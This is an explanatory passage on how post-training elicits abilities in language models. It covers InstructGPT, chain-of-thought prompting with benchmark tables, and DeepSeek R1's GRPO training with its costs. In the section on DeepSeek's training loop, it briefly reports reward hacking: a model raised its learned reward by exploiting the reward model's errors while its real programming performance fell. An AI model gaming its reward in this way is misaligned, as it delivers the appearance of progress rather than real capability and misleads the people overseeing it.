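Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following, more than 130 on three standard tests, and none on many others. Taken literally, the first figure would equal nearly six years of growth in compute. They got it by multiplying two gains read from the chart of contractors' preferences. Training on demonstrations improved on the prompted GPT-3 more than making it 30 times larger would have, and reinforcement learning then added more than a 130-fold increase in size would have.

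However, the footnote explaining this calculation multiplies 4 by 130, which gives 520. The largest GPT-3 is only about 130 times the size of the smallest one tested, so either product goes well beyond any comparison Ouyang and colleagues made. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate overly optimistic because InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning on this same measure. By their reading of the same chart, a few-shot prompt alone improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. A gain that large is due more to how badly plain GPT-3 followed instructions than to the power of the training.

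The figure of 130 for the three standard tests is not much more reliable. The tests are TruthfulQA and two summarization tests, on news articles and Reddit posts. The published scores on the two summarization tests are identical to three decimal places for all twelve models, so one set is very likely a copying error. On news summaries, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 19.6 and the 6-billion version 19.7. When more compute doesn't improve the score, almost any gain from another method looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute.

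Davidson and colleagues estimate that tuning used 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, while OpenAI's figures give 1.8%. The difference probably comes from the ordinary text that OpenAI mixed into reinforcement learning. Counting eight passages of this text for every response raises the estimated compute for that step from 0.17% to about 1.6% of pretraining, close to what OpenAI reported.

### Was the ability already there?

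Several InstructGPT results suggest that tuning elicited abilities the model already had. A prompt that took an hour to find closed a good part of the gap between the pretrained and tuned models without changing any parameters. InstructGPT could also follow instructions in French and explain computer code, although more than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little concerned code. It must have learned French and programming in pretraining. However, Ouyang and colleagues chose the French and code prompts as illustrations and did not measure the effect. In one Swedish example, InstructGPT wrote most of the requested story in English.

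Other researchers tested whether OpenAI's models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told what to fix, a task that takes more than the ability to follow instructions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that, at about 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time and InstructGPT 2.5%. At 175 billion parameters, they succeeded 38.5% and 35.6% of the time. Success depended mostly on model size, and instruction tuning made little difference.

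*Instruction Induction* (2022) tested whether models could state a task in words after seeing a few examples of it. The largest InstructGPT reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while GPT-3 was far from human performance throughout. Smaller tuned models had no significant advantage over untuned ones. Tuning may have brought out an ability that only the largest base model had, or it may be able to teach this skill only to a large enough model. The finished models' scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

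Chunting Zhou and colleagues stated the elicitation view most strongly in 2023, when they described a model called LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). They tuned it on about 1,000 carefully chosen requests and responses and found that this was enough to make a good assistant. Their superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it what form its responses should take. If so, a small set of examples should be sufficient.

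Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found the weakness of such tuning in the same year, when they trained smaller open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. People rated the imitations highly, but the models closed little of the gap to ChatGPT on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Davidson and colleagues cite the study as a sign that imitation may help only on tasks the training examples cover. They add that Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. The content of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as their style.

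Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the research institute Ai2, agrees that post-training elicits abilities from the base model but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to the chassis and engine a Formula 1 team starts the season with. The team improves the aerodynamics all year, and the best teams gain more this way than from one chassis to the next. His group raised the average score of one small model from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged. He thinks a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its scores on a narrow set of tests, but that those gains do not always carry over to harder abilities. He adds that Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone.

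The main argument against the elicitation view is that tuning can teach specific skills if there is enough data. Lambert mentions a mathematics dataset on which scores kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems has since done better. He concedes that tuning can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new. Pretraining covers so much text that he thinks it is usually safer to assume the model has seen the skill before.

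### Tests since 2025

Recent studies have tried to measure what tuning changes instead of inferring it from how few examples are needed. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* describes earlier work in which tuning mostly changed the probabilities of words related to style and safety disclaimers and had little effect on how models retrieve knowledge. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) presents a method for separating these shallow changes from deeper ones, which affect how a model relates words to one another and draws meaning from them. The shallow changes accounted for much of the effect of tuning, especially on safety and avoiding toxic language, but not all of it.

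Reasoning may be one of the exceptions. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), much of the difference between a base model and a tuned one lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but the abilities of models trained to reason seem less superficial. It also cites a study in which performance kept rising with more post-training data.

People disagree about the hypothesis partly because it is vague. Supporters have pointed to how few examples tuning needs, how few parameters have to change, and successes with no training at all. Critics have answered that many tasks need a lot of tuning before performance levels off. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) proposes a common measure based on algorithmic information theory, which defines the complexity of something as the length of the shortest program that produces it. The study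 measures how complex mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following remain given a pretrained model's parameters. By this standard, a task could need many examples and still count as superficial if tuning has to add little information.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) compares the internals of seven base models with those of their tuned versions, focusing on one feature, the use of analogies in explanations. Researchers can often represent such a feature as a direction, a pattern in the numbers inside the network that grows stronger when the feature is present. All seven base models already had the direction for analogies, but its effect on their output ranged from almost none in Gemma-2 to some in Llama-3.1 and strong in some Qwen-2.5 models. Tuning mainly adjusted how the models used the direction. This is direct evidence of elicitation for a habit of style, but it does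 not show that mathematical skill works the same way.

### How sudden it was

Researchers used human preferences as a training signal first for simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, and then for summarizing text in 2019 and 2020. In early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI gave customers beta access to an InstructGPT model trained only on demonstrations. It published the full method in March 2022. The change seemed sudden to the public because many people first encountered it in ChatGPT, released that November, which let people who had never written a few-shot prompt ask a language model for something and get it. Christiano, who expects AI progress to be gradual, co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper.

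ChatGPT also had a newer base model than GPT-3, so tuning does not explain everything that users noticed. The InstructGPT experiments isolate the effect of tuning better because they start from the same GPT-3 models. At the largest size, people preferred the tuned model's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, while accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 78.1% to 80.7% and scores on reading and translation fell.

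## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its steps before it answers by changing only the prompt, not the model's parameters. In 2022 it tripled the score of one version of GPT-3 on school mathematics problems, about eighteen months after GPT-3 users had noticed the effect. Later work found large gains mostly in mathematics and logic, and many current models write out their steps without being asked to.

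### One problem asked two ways

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method by asking a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before the question they place a solved example in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three balls each. If the example gives only its answer, 11, the model also gives only an answer, 27, which is wrong. If the example first works out that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven, the model also works in steps. It subtracts 20 from 23, adds 6 to the remaining 3, and correctly answers 9.

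"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used the same eight handwritten examples, each with its reasoning steps, on four of its five sets of arithmetic problems. No alternative wordings were tried. The comparison prompt contained solved examples without the steps, so any difference in score comes from the steps.

### Why written steps can help

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. The largest GPT-3 model has 96. If the model has to answer immediately, it gets 96 layers of sequential work whether the problem needs one operation or ten. If it first writes an intermediate step such as "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the text, and the next pass through the layers can start from it. A chain of fifty tokens allows up to 4,800 (50 × 96) layers of sequential work before the answer. Harder problems tend to get longer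 chains, so the model also uses more computation on them.

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer that can write enough intermediate notes can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps. One example is tracking a ball under one of five cups while someone swaps the cups many times. Each swap requires one simple update, which depends on the update before it. Earlier proofs imply that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long series of swaps if it must answer immediately, assuming a widely believed conjecture about the limits of parallel computing. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can do it if it may write a note after each swap.

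These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters on very long problems. The apple problem has only two operations, so 96 layers should be plenty. Chain-of-thought prompting more likely helps on such short problems because pretraining text contains many worked solutions and sums like 23 − 20 = 3, and probably much less text that trains a model to do two operations without writing down the result of the first.

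Wei and colleagues tested some rival explanations on the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA by changing what the examples in the prompt contained and measuring the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps, while many MAWPS problems take only one or two.

| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
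| Steps in words, then the answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| The answer, then the steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |

Having the model write an equation before the answer helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the word problem into an equation. Putting the steps after the answer did not help, so the examples did more than help the model recall relevant knowledge.

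The dots were a test of whether extra computation is enough by itself. The model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation, and it did no better than when it gave only the answer. This fits the sequential-steps explanation, because every dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far. No intermediate result goes back in as text for another pass through all the layers. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that transformers can learn to benefit from dots on some artificial tasks, but only after training designed for the purpose.

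### How large a model has to be

Small models gained nothing on GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model Wei and colleagues tested solved with each kind of prompt. The GPT-3 rows are for instruction-tuned versions whose sizes the researchers inferred. Codex is a relative of GPT-3 for writing code, and the researchers did not give its size.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
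|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues write that the gains appear only at around 100 billion parameters, but their results put the threshold lower for some models. PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1 to 4.4, and every model with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse with reasoning steps than without. The threshold also depends on the task. PaLM's score for judging whether a sentence about sport was plausible rose from 55.1 to 75.2 at only 8 billion parameters.

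GSM8K counts only exactly correct answers, which can make steady improvement look sudden, as the dispute over emergent abilities showed. But the small models were far from solving these problems. They wrote fluent chains that made no sense, and sometimes never reached an answer. To find out how greater size helps, the researchers read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. Of these, 20 misinterpreted the problem, 18 left out a step, and 7 had other faults. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces come from a 4-foot wire, the model multiplied 4 by 6. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM converted the feet to inches first and got 8. It also corrected a large share of the other mistakes.

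Chains of thought that led to a right answer were almost always sound. The researchers checked 50 such chains from LaMDA and found that at most two had reached the answer by luck. They warn that this would not hold for multiple-choice questions, where a wrong argument can easily lead to the right option.

### "Let's think step by step"

Much of the gain did not require the eight worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) removed them and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model had written its reasoning, they added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a final answer. The table gives scores for the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Wei and colleagues used.

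| Benchmark | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic in several steps) | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 22.4 | 33.5 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| AddSub (simple addition and subtraction) | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2 | 57.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 68.8 | 64.6 |

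The phrase helped on problems with several dependent steps, but had no effect or did slight harm on others. PaLM with 540 billion parameters gained about as much on GSM8K, from 12.5 to 43.0. Worked examples were still better than the phrase. With eight of them, GPT-3 scored 48.7 on GSM8K and 93.0 on MultiArith, compared with 15.6 and 33.8 with eight examples without steps. Like the worked examples, the phrase did not help small models.

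Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. The model answered 77.3% of the problems correctly when its answer started with "First," and 57.5% with "Let's think." It got 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", close to the 17.7% it got with no phrase. The gain therefore came from phrases that led the model to start writing steps.

Some of the measured gains depended on the baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the phrase seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8. But when the researchers reworded the request for the final answer, the score without reasoning was already 54.3, and the phrase lowered it to 52.3. The gains on MultiArith and GSM8K changed little with the new wording.

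### Voting among many chains

A model usually picks the most probable next token at each point, which gives one chain per question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) instead had the model choose tokens partly at random to produce 40 chains, then took the most common final answer. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 40% of its attempts. About 16 of 40 chains will then give the right answer. If the other 24 are spread evenly over eight wrong answers, each gets about three votes and the right answer wins. Voting fails when the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one.

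On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a later Codex model from 60.1% to 78.0%. LaMDA's accuracy rose from 17.1% to 27.7%, and UL2's from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting requires answers that can be compared exactly, so it works better for arithmetic than for essays.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole chain, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1 with this method, about the same as with plain counting, because it assigned almost equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Agreement between chains therefore contained information about correctness that the model's probabilities did not.

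Both methods use more test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the length of the worked examples that one chain uses up to ten times as much compute as an answer alone. At that rate, forty chains would use up to 400 times as much. The increase is trivial for a user asking one question, but it matters to a company that answers millions.

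### How long the ability lay unused

Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3, users found that it failed simple arithmetic problems when they asked directly but could often solve them if a character in a story worked through them step by step. Some of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. Gwern Branwen, a writer who collected early experiments with the model, traces the discovery to July 2020.

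Researchers had gotten models to write intermediate steps even earlier. Wei and colleagues credit Wang Ling and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network from scratch to explain its solutions to word problems in ordinary language. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K and fine-tuned GPT-3 on its written solutions. The same year, Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained models to use a "scratchpad" for intermediate results, which let the models add ten-digit numbers and predict the output of short computer programs. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, notes that Nye and colleagues also tried putting solved scratchpad examples in the prompt, which Kojima and colleagues say worked less well than training.

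The nearest precursor was a GPT-3 prompt that needed no training or examples, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published it in 2021 and demonstrated it on a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure how well it worked in general. Kojima and colleagues included it among their sixteen phrases, and it scored 72.2 on MultiArith, 6.5 points below the best. Almost all of that gain was therefore available a year before anyone measured it.

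Wei and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2022, eighteen months after the first user reports. Training compute for notable models, growing 4.1-fold a year, would have increased about eightfold in that time. People with no special equipment found the idea, but it had little visible effect until researchers described it as a method and tested it on standard problems.

The delay doesn't prove that the whole gain was available in 2020. Kojima and colleagues found that their phrase also helped the original GPT-3, so some of the ability was already there, but later training added a lot. Wang and colleagues gave the same worked examples to two versions of Codex, both based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The earlier version solved 14.6% of GSM8K problems and the later one 60.1%. A user who perfected the prompt in 2020 might have gained far less than one who did so in 2022.

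How sudden the gain looks also depends on the comparison. Changing the prompt immediately raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 15.6% to 46.9%, but it raised the record on that benchmark much less. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had already reached 55% by tuning GPT-3 on 7,500 solved problems and training a second model, a verifier, to choose the best of 100 attempts. PaLM with eight worked examples beat that by only two points, and Codex beat it by eight. Voting then raised the record to 78%. The prompt's main contribution was to replace thousands of training examples with eight, so that anyone who could query a large model could get the result.

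Chain-of-thought prompting is a good example of elicitation. It supports one worry of people who expect sudden jumps, that a model already in public use can have abilities nobody has measured, and that a sentence added to the prompt can bring them out. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompts give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Davidson and colleagues apply this to safety tests, recommending that developers test for dangerous abilities with the best methods available and set their limits some way below the level that would cause concern. But the added sentence works only on a model that has already had a very large training run.

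### The compute-equivalent gain of a prompt

Davidson and colleagues used Wei and colleagues' PaLM results to estimate the gain in terms of training compute. Google trained all three sizes of PaLM on 780 billion tokens, so training compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the 540-billion-parameter model took about nine times as much as the 62-billion one. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 29.9% with chain-of-thought prompting, while the largest scored 17.9% without it. The prompt was therefore equivalent to at least nine times the training compute, or about 1.6 years of compute growth. The same comparison gives a gain of about nine times on MAWPS and on the sports questions. On joining the last letters of two words, even the smallest PaLM with chain-of-thought prompting beat the largest without it, which implies a gain of more than 67 times. On most other benchmarks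 the gains were smaller.

Each of these numbers applies only to a particular task and model size. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM did worse with steps than without, so the gain at that size was below 1. The figure of 67 is high mostly because size helped little on the letters task, where PaLM's score without steps rose only from 2.6 to 7.6 between the smallest and largest versions.

PaLM was also a poor baseline. The largest version trained on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, when the usual rule of thumb for efficient training is 20. A better-trained model with the same compute would have scored higher without steps, and the prompt's advantage would have been smaller. Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from models that Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic had tested in 2023, which were probably closer to efficient training. They drew a line through the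 scores, without steps, of a 52-billion and a 175-billion-parameter model, using a logarithmic scale for size:

score = m × log(parameters) + p

They then found the size at which this line reaches the score that the 52-billion-parameter model gets with steps. Suppose, for example, that the 52- and 175-billion-parameter models score 60 and 66 without steps, and that steps raise the smaller model's score to 62. The line reaches 62 a third of the way along, at 52 × (175/52)^(1/3), or about 78 billion parameters. The gain is 78/52, or 1.5.

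On seven of eight benchmarks, the results ranged from 1.2 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to 2.0 on HellaSwag. These gains are worth between about six weeks and six months of compute growth. The eighth benchmark, AQuA, gave 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues call meaningless. Without reasoning steps, the larger model scored worse on AQuA than the smaller one, so the line relating score to model size sloped downwards and an improvement appeared to match a smaller model. The prompt raised the larger model's AQuA score by more than ten points.

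The two estimates differ partly because the second set of benchmarks contained little mathematics apart from AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also had only two useful model sizes, so each line is drawn through two points and its margin of error can't be estimated. Together, the estimates suggest a gain of about nine on multi-step arithmetic and less than two on general knowledge.

Other prompting methods show the same spread. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from few-shot prompting at about 2 on two question-answering benchmarks and at more than 26 on a third, SuperGLUE. On SuperGLUE, a GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters that was given solved examples beat the largest version given none.

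Google tuned PaLM on scientific text to make Minerva, then added voting. Voting raised the estimated gain from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 1,700 to 1.2 million on MATH, a set of competition problems. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible and attribute them to the assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

### Where the prompt helps, and where it no longer does

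Wei and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to help most when a task needs several steps, the model is large, and increasing model size does little to improve performance without it. On the simplest MAWPS problems, which take one operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the method. On CommonsenseQA, the method lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. Performance also depended on who wrote the examples. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. Two co-authors could not write examples that taught a model to reverse a list of five items, but with a third co-author's examples the model did so perfectly.

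Zayne Sprague and colleagues examined where chain-of-thought prompting helps in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), using results from more than 100 papers and their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published results, it added an average of about 14 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as manipulating letters, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic, but less than one point on everything else. On MMLU, which mixes mathematics with many other subjects, nearly all of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. Sprague and colleagues also found that writing out steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and that models did better still if they wrote the problem in a formal language and passed it to a program to solve.

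Many chat models now write out their working on mathematics problems without being asked, and developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards long chains of reasoning leading to correct answers. In 2025 Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested how much asking models to think step by step still helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gained about three percentage points on average, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three. The three models took between 20% and 80% longer to answer when given the request.

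Models without that training gained more. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by about 13 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about 12, although GPT-4o mini's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. These gains were measured against prompts that told the model to answer directly. Asking for steps added less when the researchers let the models respond as they normally would, because several were already writing steps. OpenAI's guidance for developers now describes step-by-step prompts as unnecessary for its reasoning models.

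## Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting gets models to write out reasoning steps without training them to do so, whereas reinforcement learning for reasoning trains a model to write whatever steps lead it to correct answers. OpenAI released the first widely used model trained this way, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with comparable results four months later. The reinforcement learning took a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that it improved results on mathematics and science tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. Much of that gain comes from the models writing much longer answers, which makes them more expensive to use.

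### DeepSeek's training loop

DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone and described the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek skipped instruction tuning because it suspected that human-written solutions, which often leave out checking and second thoughts, would limit what the model could find for itself. Each training step works as follows:

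1. The developers take 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes 16 responses to each question. The prompt tells it to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards, each inside its own pair of markers.
3. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on test cases. A response earns a reward for being right and another for using the markers correctly. Nothing scores the reasoning itself.
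4. The learning algorithm makes the better responses to each question more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million responses to roughly 208,000 different questions.

The algorithm in the fourth step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers had introduced in early 2024 as a simpler form of PPO, the method behind InstructGPT. PPO usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict from partway through a response how well it will turn out. GRPO drops that network and grades each response against the others in its group. If r_i is the reward for response i, its advantage is

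A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then tries to maximize the following quantity, averaged over questions:

(1/G) × Σ [ min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i) − β·D_i ]

G is the number of responses in the group. The ratio ρ_i is the probability of response i under the current model divided by its probability under the version of the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, so a good response earns no further credit once it is 1+ε times as likely. D_i penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

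Suppose the cookery model gets the earlier egg question, in which a recipe for four takes two eggs and the cook is serving twelve. It writes four responses, and only the first is correct. For simplicity, the example leaves out the reward for format.

| Response | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve is three times four, so three times two | 6 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Eight more people, so eight more eggs | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
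| Two eggs for each person | 24 | 0 | −0.58 |
| No working | 8 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. The ratio ρ starts at 1, so the update raises the probability of the first response and lowers the probabilities of the other three, each about a third as strongly. If three of the four had been right, the wrong response would have had an advantage of −1.73 and each right one 0.58. A rare success or failure therefore has the most influence on the update.

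If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it. With 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has about a 15% chance of at least one success. If it solves the problem once in ten thousand tries, the chance is 0.16%.

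DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks. When it used one to train for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The model was exploiting errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. A program that checks a number is much harder to exploit, but it limits the method to questions with checkable answers.

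### R1-Zero and R1

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting among many attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model hardly used "wait" in the early steps, but began using it much more often after step 8,000.

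DeepSeek presents these habits as strategies the model developed without being taught. The training schedule may partly explain when they appeared. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and reports that performance and response length both jumped as a result.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1, from the same base in several stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it fine-tuned the base model on about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of which were correct reasoning produced by the model from the previous stage. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and safety. The first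 fine-tuning step made the model worse than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, with a score of 59.0% on AIME, but the reinforcement learning that followed raised this to 74.0%.

The table compares both models with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary instruction-tuned model built from the same base model, and with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI reported the o1 scores.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
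| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2 | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
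| IFEval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 | not given |

The gains are largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and small on recalling facts or repairing real software. DeepSeek says it had applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering because each test took a long time to run. R1-Zero was much worse than V3 at following instructions, so reinforcement learning on reasoning did not replace instruction tuning.

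The size of the gain on AIME depends on the baseline. R1-Zero scored 62 points above its own starting point but only 39 above V3, which had the same base model and ordinary post-training. V3 is also an imperfect baseline because, as Epoch AI notes, DeepSeek trained it partly on output from an earlier version of R1 that was built on an older base model.

Some of the test questions may have leaked into the pretraining data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it acknowledges that its filter could not catch paraphrases. The web pages in that data also included many answers written by OpenAI's models. So although R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no human examples, its base model may already have learned something about reasoning from other AI systems.

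### What the training cost

DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero. It counts this as 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Creating training data for R1 cost another $10,000 and training R1 cost $82,000, which brings the total to $294,000. This excludes salaries, experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $6 million in computing.

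R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it increases by 3.75% in about ten days.

Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much higher cost of about $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining, for about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. It assumed that the model had generated about two trillion tokens, but under DeepSeek's published settings, R1-Zero could have generated at most 0.2 trillion, from 5.3 million responses at maximum length. R1's additional training was shorter, so the lower cost is more credible.

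Other developers used even less reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 10^20 FLOP for this stage, less than 0.01% of its pretraining compute, and that Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1%. Both had first trained on reasoning written by other companies' models, so these figures show only how much compute it took to catch up with existing models.

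### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, scored among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, and was more accurate than people with PhDs on GPQA. OpenAI described the training only as a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, but reported that o1's performance rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking.

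DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January 2025 with its parameters and a technical report, 130 days after o1-preview. The largest training runs would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 in that time. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and claimed that the two largest matched OpenAI's o1-mini.

The 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1 are probably not the time DeepSeek needed to copy OpenAI's idea, because both companies were already working on similar ideas. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and DeepSeek already had GRPO in early 2024, well before o1 appeared. The release of o1 showed publicly that these ideas worked.

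After DeepSeek's release, much smaller teams could use the method. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several open projects, including DeepScaleR, whose developers reported spending about $4,500. They started with a model that DeepSeek had already trained, and DeepSeek had built on a base model that cost millions of dollars. The training loop takes less than a page to describe, but it works only on a model that can already solve some of the problems.

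### The compute-equivalent gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models in 2025. They took the training compute and benchmark scores of one developer's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve f that gives the score for any amount of compute. Then they paired a reasoning model with its likely non-reasoning counterpart and read the curve backwards:

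gain = f⁻¹(score of the reasoning model) / training compute of the non-reasoning model

If the curve rises from 50% to 75% when compute increases tenfold, a reasoning model that scores 75% has a gain of 10 over a non-reasoning counterpart that scores 50%. On GPQA Diamond, this method gave o1 a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated it on two sets of mathematics problems and with several versions of o1, o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most estimates fell between 1 and 100, with a central value of around 10.

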